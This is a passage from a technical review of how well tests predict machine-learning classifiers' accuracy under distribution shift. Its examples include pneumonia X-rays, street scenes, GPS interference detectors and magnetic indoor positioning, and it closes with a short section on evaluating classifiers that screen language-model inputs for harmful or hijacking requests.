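Often a user needs only to know whether accuracy has fallen too far. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *Suitability Filter*. They train a small logistic regression on labelled ID data to estimate the probability that the classifier is right about each case. Its inputs are 12 features of the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two scores. They average these probabilities separately over a labelled test set and the user's unlabelled data.

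The filter outputs "suitable" only if the data reject the hypothesis that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise it outputs "inconclusive", which can mean either a real decline or too little data.

In nearly 29,000 experiments on FMoW satellite images, with a margin of zero, the filter never approved a dataset on which accuracy was more than 3 points lower than on the test set. It wrongly approved a few datasets with smaller declines. It approved over 80% of datasets on which accuracy was more than 3 points higher. The experiments were far from independent, because they combined three networks with 46 sets of user data and many splits of the ID data.

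The test's guarantee depends on the estimated probabilities being accurate both on ID data and in deployment. Suppose true and estimated accuracy are both 0.80 on the test set, but in deployment true accuracy is 0.70 and the estimate is 0.78. With a margin of 0.05 and a large enough sample, the filter would approve the classifier despite a 10-point fall in accuracy. Pouget and colleagues propose occasionally labelling a small deployment sample and adjusting the margin by the error in the estimate. Here the estimate is 0.08 too high, so the margin becomes −0.03 and the filter would require an estimate of at least 0.83. They also restrict the method to covariate shift, which excludes a change in prevalence like the one in the pneumonia example.

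### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

If engineers know what has changed, they can make the same change to old data that already have labels. Leest and colleagues do this for both population changes and software faults. One example is a classifier that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Users who stop listening are more likely to cancel, but a failed table join that erases users' recorded activity doesn't affect whether they cancel.

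One existing method assumes that the population has changed, and reweights old cases to resemble current ones. Another, optimal transport, assumes that a fault has altered only the recorded values, so it matches each current case to an old one and copies its label. The table gives the average error in estimating the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
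|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Either method did worse than ignoring the shift when its assumption was wrong. Leest and colleagues therefore model both kinds of change together. They use the system's records, such as a flag for each failed join, to reproduce the fault on labelled data at its current rate. They then reweight the cases so that the unaffected variables match the current population, and score the classifier on the reweighted data.

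When values were missing from the music data, the average error in accuracy was 3.0 points with this method, 4.9 with ordinary reweighting and 13.5 when assuming no change. The combined method usually had the lowest error, but when values were missing from the loan default data, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score.

The experimenters introduced all the faults themselves and, in the main tests, specified in the method's input which faults had occurred. Real faults may go unnoticed, and reweighting can reproduce a change in the population only through the variables it uses. In a 12-week example, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled. The fall was already in the original data, and its cause is unknown.

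### Why some assumption is always necessary

Unlabelled data show which inputs occur in deployment, but the same inputs can have different labels. A user with no recorded listening may have lost interest, or a failed join may have lost their records. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that a tester can estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the training distribution and the deployment inputs, determine the probability of each label given each input. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift.

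The share of patients flagged is not enough to tell label shift from covariate shift. Suppose the classifier flagged 4.1% of X-rayed patients in August, when 0.1% had pneumonia, and flags 11.6% in winter. Under label shift, an outbreak has made 10% of patients sick, and accuracy is 0.944. Under covariate shift, the hospital is X-raying more people with suspicious-looking lungs, but a flagged patient is no more likely to have pneumonia than in August, so only about 0.25% are sick and accuracy is 0.886. The images might rule out one explanation, but two populations can have identical images and different rates of disease.

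A few labels can distinguish between the two explanations when thousands of unlabelled X-rays cannot. In the outbreak, 69% of flagged patients have pneumonia, compared with 2% under the other explanation. If doctors examined ten flagged patients, they would expect about seven cases in an outbreak and would probably find none otherwise.

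## How well have stress tests predicted measured performance in real settings?

Stress tests have predicted real performance best when they reproduced the actual change between training and deployment, such as a new make of X-ray machine. Their forecasts have been much worse when the artificial change only loosely resembled the real one, or when deployment lay beyond the tested range. Few researchers have extrapolated linearly from a sweep of the shift parameter and then checked the forecast against real data. Most comparisons use a single shifted condition, so they test whether a stress test is realistic but not whether a tester can extrapolate from it.

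### Generated X-rays

The closest agreement comes from Stammel and colleagues, who generated images of how a patient's X-ray might have looked on a different machine. They trained a generative model on chest X-rays labelled with the make of scanner and the patient's recorded sex. The model compresses an image into hidden variables and can rebuild it from those variables plus the scanner and sex. To make a counterfactual image, they kept a patient's hidden variables, changed the scanner or the sex, and rebuilt the image, which should show much the same anatomy as the original.

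They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from only one manufacturer or only one sex, and used the generated images to predict how performance would change on the other. Each comparison covered 18 classifiers, one for each combination of three network designs, three seeds and two training groups. They also tried five ordinary alterations, namely blur and changes in brightness, contrast, gamma and sharpness. In a further test, classifiers trained on mammograms from one scanner model rated breast density on images from three others.

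The table compares the predictions with the changes measured on real images. Errors for the X-rays are in hundredths of average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Errors for the mammograms are in hundredths of AUROC.

| What changed | Average error, generated images | Average error, best ordinary alteration | Correlation with real change, generated images | Highest correlation, ordinary alterations | Right direction, generated images |
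|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 2.5 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Sex | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 1.3 | 3.9 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The comparison favors the ordinary alterations, because a tester would not have known in advance which of the five would do best. All five underestimated the fall in performance on images from Philips scanners. Performance rose on images from the other manufacturer, IDC. The generated images predicted this rise, but the ordinary alterations did not.

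The correlation of 0.93 for scanners is weaker evidence about individual classifiers than it seems, because it pools nine classifiers tested on Philips images, where performance fell, with nine tested on IDC images, where it rose. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was only 0.49. Of the 153 pairs of classifiers, 81 combine one from each group. A test that predicted all 18 rises and falls correctly but ordered the classifiers within each group at random would therefore have a τ of about 81/153, or 0.53. The generated images predicted the effect of a change of scanner, but perhaps not which classifier would be most robust to it. The correlation of 0.95 also pools groups, in this case four groups of nine. Its τ was 0.83, while putting the four groups in the right order, with random order within each, would give about 0.77.

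The generative model had also trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses. A hospital could therefore use the method without labelled images from a new machine, but it would still need some unlabelled ones. The experimenters also selected the real images so that age and the share of pneumonia matched the original test set. Without this step, pneumonia would have appeared in 6% of one manufacturer's images and 2% of the other's. Average precision depends on prevalence, so a hospital would have to forecast that effect separately.

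### Artificial and real weather

Ordinary alterations can also predict real results if they match the shift. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. It compared each model's score on photographs artificially corrupted at severity level 3 with its score on photographs taken in bad weather or at night.

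| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it can predict. The brightness corruption was a weak predictor of performance at night, which is less surprising because it makes images lighter rather than darker.

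Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers do not need to photograph real bad weather. That may be reasonable for ranking models by their average robustness, but a correlation across models does not show how much accuracy each model will lose. If every model lost exactly twice as much accuracy in real snow as in artificial snow, the correlation could be perfect, yet every forecast based on artificial snow would be half the true loss.

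### Forecasts beyond the tested range

A simulated sweep shows that linear extrapolation can fail even when the kind of shift is exactly right. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) studied 13 detectors of interference with satellite navigation, such as jamming, which drowns out the signal, and spoofing, which imitates it. The simulation multiplied the strength of the interference by a factor that was 1 in the original test and smaller in the shifted ones, which made the interference harder to detect. The optimism gap is the original AUROC minus the shifted AUROC, averaged over detectors and types of interference.

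| Strength of interference | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.064 |

The line that best fits the first three gaps gives a forecast at 0.2 of

$$\frac{0.002+0.010+0.019}{3}+2\times\frac{0.019-0.002}{2}=0.027$$

which is less than half of the measured 0.064. Measurement noise, which extrapolation multiplies, is not the main problem here, since the three points lie almost exactly on the line. A parabola through them does little better, with a forecast of 0.029.

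A simple model accounts for the sudden growth. If a detector's scores with and without interference are normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Suppose d is 6 at full strength and shrinks in proportion to the strength. AUROC is then 0.995 at a strength of 0.6, 0.955 at 0.4 and 0.802 at 0.2. The early reductions in d barely lower AUROC because the two distributions still overlap very little. The probit transform would make this detector's curve a straight line, but it need not straighten an average over many different detectors.

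Because the data are simulated, this sweep tests extrapolation but not realism. Baweja also used recordings of real GPS signals alongside a spoofer that transmitted at several power levels. In the session with the widest range, four detectors had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 at the lowest power. At higher powers their AUROCs were 0.16 lower on average, and at the highest they fell below 0.5. Detection became harder as the spoofer grew stronger because a strong counterfeit looked healthier than the genuine signal. Applying the simulated trend to this spoofer would have given the wrong direction, since detection in the simulation became harder as the interference weakened.

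Baweja tried to predict each detector's gap from its scores in the original test, using a regression fitted to other detectors. R² was 0.47 in the simulation but only 0.11 on recordings from a large field trial, where the shift was from a stationary receiver to a moving one. For attack types left out of the regression's fitting data, the field predictions were worse than guessing the average gap.

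Evidence from regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, supports the same conclusion. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 methods of producing a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. They tested these methods on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift, including "soft" and "hard". Under the soft shift, the test data overlapped the training data but contained more extreme cases. Under the hard shift, the test data came from outside the training range or from a new regime, such as a sensor's first winter.

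Eleven of the methods always gave a range. Their average coverage, the share of true values inside the range, was 0.81 to 0.96 without a shift, 0.81 to 0.94 under the soft shift, and 0.40 to 0.75 under the hard shift. Extrapolating from the small change under the soft shift would have missed most of the drop in coverage under the hard shift.

The kind of hard shift mattered more than the choice of method. Coverage averaged 0.46 on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 0.81 on the two with a new regime, a difference of 0.35. Two methods picked at random from the eleven differed by 0.13 on average. Because only two datasets had a new regime, some of the 0.35 difference could come from those particular datasets, although every method did worse under extrapolation.

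One reason for the failures is that decision-tree methods predict a constant value beyond the range of their training data. In a dataset on the heating of buildings, the training data stopped at a glazed area of 25%. Two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at both 25% and 40% glazing, but the true average at 40% was 25.4 kWh/m². A sweep up to 25% would not have revealed this problem, because the trees could follow the trend within that range.

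A sweep over time can be just as uninformative if the change is abrupt. For an air-quality sensor calibrated before December, one method's coverage was at least 0.93 on held-out hours from the calibration period, but only 0.69 to 0.74 in every month from December to March. There was no gradual decline beforehand from which to extrapolate.

Validation gains from tuning also barely predicted gains under the hard shift. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on training data and recorded how much its validation score improved. That improvement had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the improvement on unshifted test data, 0.40 under the soft shift and 0.04 under the hard shift.

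Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, similarly found that calibration was a useful guide to the better models under the smaller of two climate shifts but a weak one under the larger. They tested models that estimate how climate change affects the risk of extreme wildfire growth, using simulated data for which they knew the true effect. The models' calibration error had a median correlation with the error in the estimated effect of 0.76 for a comparison of the present with the milder pre-industrial climate, and 0.36 for a comparison with a much hotter future.

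### Several changes at once

Deployment often shifts the data in several ways at once, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained more than 100,000 models on 168 pairs of training and test data. They removed or rebalanced training images to create three kinds of shift: a spurious correlation, a rare attribute, and an attribute value that never appeared in training. In one dataset, nearly all squares were red and all hearts blue in training, while the test images combined shapes and colours freely.

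Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones, but adding another shift to a spurious correlation made almost no difference. Perhaps a classifier that relies mainly on colour uses little other evidence that a second shift could disrupt. If a spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy by 30 points and an unseen background alone lowered it by 10, a forecast of a 40-point drop for both together would then be too pessimistic.

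Jeon and colleagues retrained their models for each combination, so their result does not show how one fixed classifier performs under two shifts separately and then together. It is still a good reason to test combinations directly, as Stammel and colleagues did when they changed scanner and sex in the same image. Among the 26 training methods compared, those that helped against one shift also tended to help against the others. Runs that differ only in seed show little such consistency, but they also differ from one another far less than these methods do.

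Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognise a person's location in a disused silver mine from small distortions of the Earth's magnetic field, measured by phone. Most of the 95 classes combined a stretch of tunnel with a walking direction. The same networks were tested again 34 months later with a new model of phone. Several conditions had changed by then, and so had the test itself.

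The table gives the median score for 112 network configurations, each trained with three ways of setting aside test data. The score is precision, calculated for each location and then averaged. The later scores cover only the 42 classes that were still accessible.

| What the original test held out | Original score | Score 34 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Random portions of the same recordings | 0.992 | 0.333 |
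| One phone | 0.797 | 0.342 |
| One phone and one person | 0.532 | 0.343 |

The harder the original test, the closer its score was to the later one, although even the hardest test was too optimistic. The random test was nearly useless as a forecast because neighbouring windows overlapped, sharing 99.86% of their samples in some configurations, so the networks had already seen near-exact copies of the test cases. With an input type that failed everywhere excluded, the random test's ranking of configurations was unrelated to the ranking under either harder test. The rank correlation between the two harder tests was 0.82.

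Platte and colleagues also show how easily someone could misread the size of the decline. With the best type of input, the median score fell from 0.656 to 0.187, an apparent drop of 47.0 points. But the experimenters could no longer reach 53 of the 95 classes, and the metric gave each of those a score of zero. The score on the remaining 42 was 0.422, and

$$0.422\times\frac{42}{95}=0.187$$

so 23.5 points of the drop came from the metric and the missing classes. No change in the networks' ability to recognise the remaining places was involved.

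The other 23.4 points have several possible causes. The phone was new, the magnetic field may have changed, and the experimenters had to rebuild the location markers, some of them in slightly different places. Counting an answer as right if it named a neighbouring stretch raised the score to 0.636, only 2.1 points below the original. But guessing would produce about half of that gain, and the original score was graded by the stricter rule. So real changes in the magnetic signals lowered the score by at most about 23 points. A median of 18% of the networks' answers also named places that were no longer accessible, a different kind of failure that the score of 0.422 doesn't take into account.

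Once labels arrive, a forecaster can check whether a missed forecast came from a new mix of cases or from new behaviour within the mix. Singh and colleagues write the change in expected loss as

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0]-\mathbb{E}_0[Z_0]}_{\text{new mix of inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1-Z_0]}_{\text{new outcomes for the same inputs}}$$

where Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected losses for a given input in the old and new settings, and the subscript on 𝔼 shows which setting's inputs to average over.

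Their example is a classifier that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. Suppose that a quarter of patients in the first hospital are high-risk, and that the classifier is 70% accurate for them and 90% accurate for the rest. In the second hospital, only 15% are high-risk. A sweep over the share of high-risk patients would forecast 87% accuracy there. If the true figure is 83% because accuracy for high-risk patients has fallen 27 points, to 43%, then the new patient mix raises overall accuracy by 2 points and the change in outcomes lowers it by 4. Overall accuracy therefore falls by only 2 points, despite the much larger drop for high-risk patients.

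### Classifiers that screen language model inputs

Developers use classifiers to detect harmful requests and attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. Ordinary tests can be misleading because a classifier may learn to recognise the source of a text instead of the attack. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets, six entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each test dataset was excluded from training.

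This average is a poor forecast for any single new source. On six datasets with official test sets, leaving the whole dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. The method also trains a new classifier for each omitted dataset, so it estimates how well a training procedure generalizes to new data rather than how well one deployed classifier will perform. It doesn't cover attackers who study the classifier and adapt, which Fomin treats as a separate problem.

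Production traffic can also differ from benchmarks in ways the tests did not cover. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), classifiers that read a model's activations struggle with very long inputs and many-turn conversations. Tests that vary only the topic or type of attack in short messages would not reveal this.

Privacy rules often prevent anyone from reading users' messages, which makes it especially hard to compare forecasts with production results. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested whether a second model could judge a screening classifier's decisions in place of a human reviewer. They used three openly available classifiers, with average accuracies of 0.58, 0.68 and 0.69 over 13 datasets. For each dataset, the judge saw labelled examples only from the other 12.

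The best judges correctly assessed 84%, 79% and 83% of the decisions, respectively. Assuming every decision was correct would have been right 58%, 68% and 69% of the time. But for the classifier with an accuracy of 0.68, the best judge beat that assumption on only six of the 13 datasets. When the judge had only a scrambled numerical representation instead of the text, the change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 3.1.

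A judge that helps find individual errors can still give a biased estimate of overall accuracy, just as the share of patients a classifier flags can be a poor estimate of the share who are sick. The same confusion-matrix calculation would correct this bias if the judge flagged right decisions at the same rate on production traffic as on the labelled data, and did the same for wrong decisions. Faulkner and colleagues found that performance varied sharply between datasets, so a company would need some labelled production cases to check the correction.
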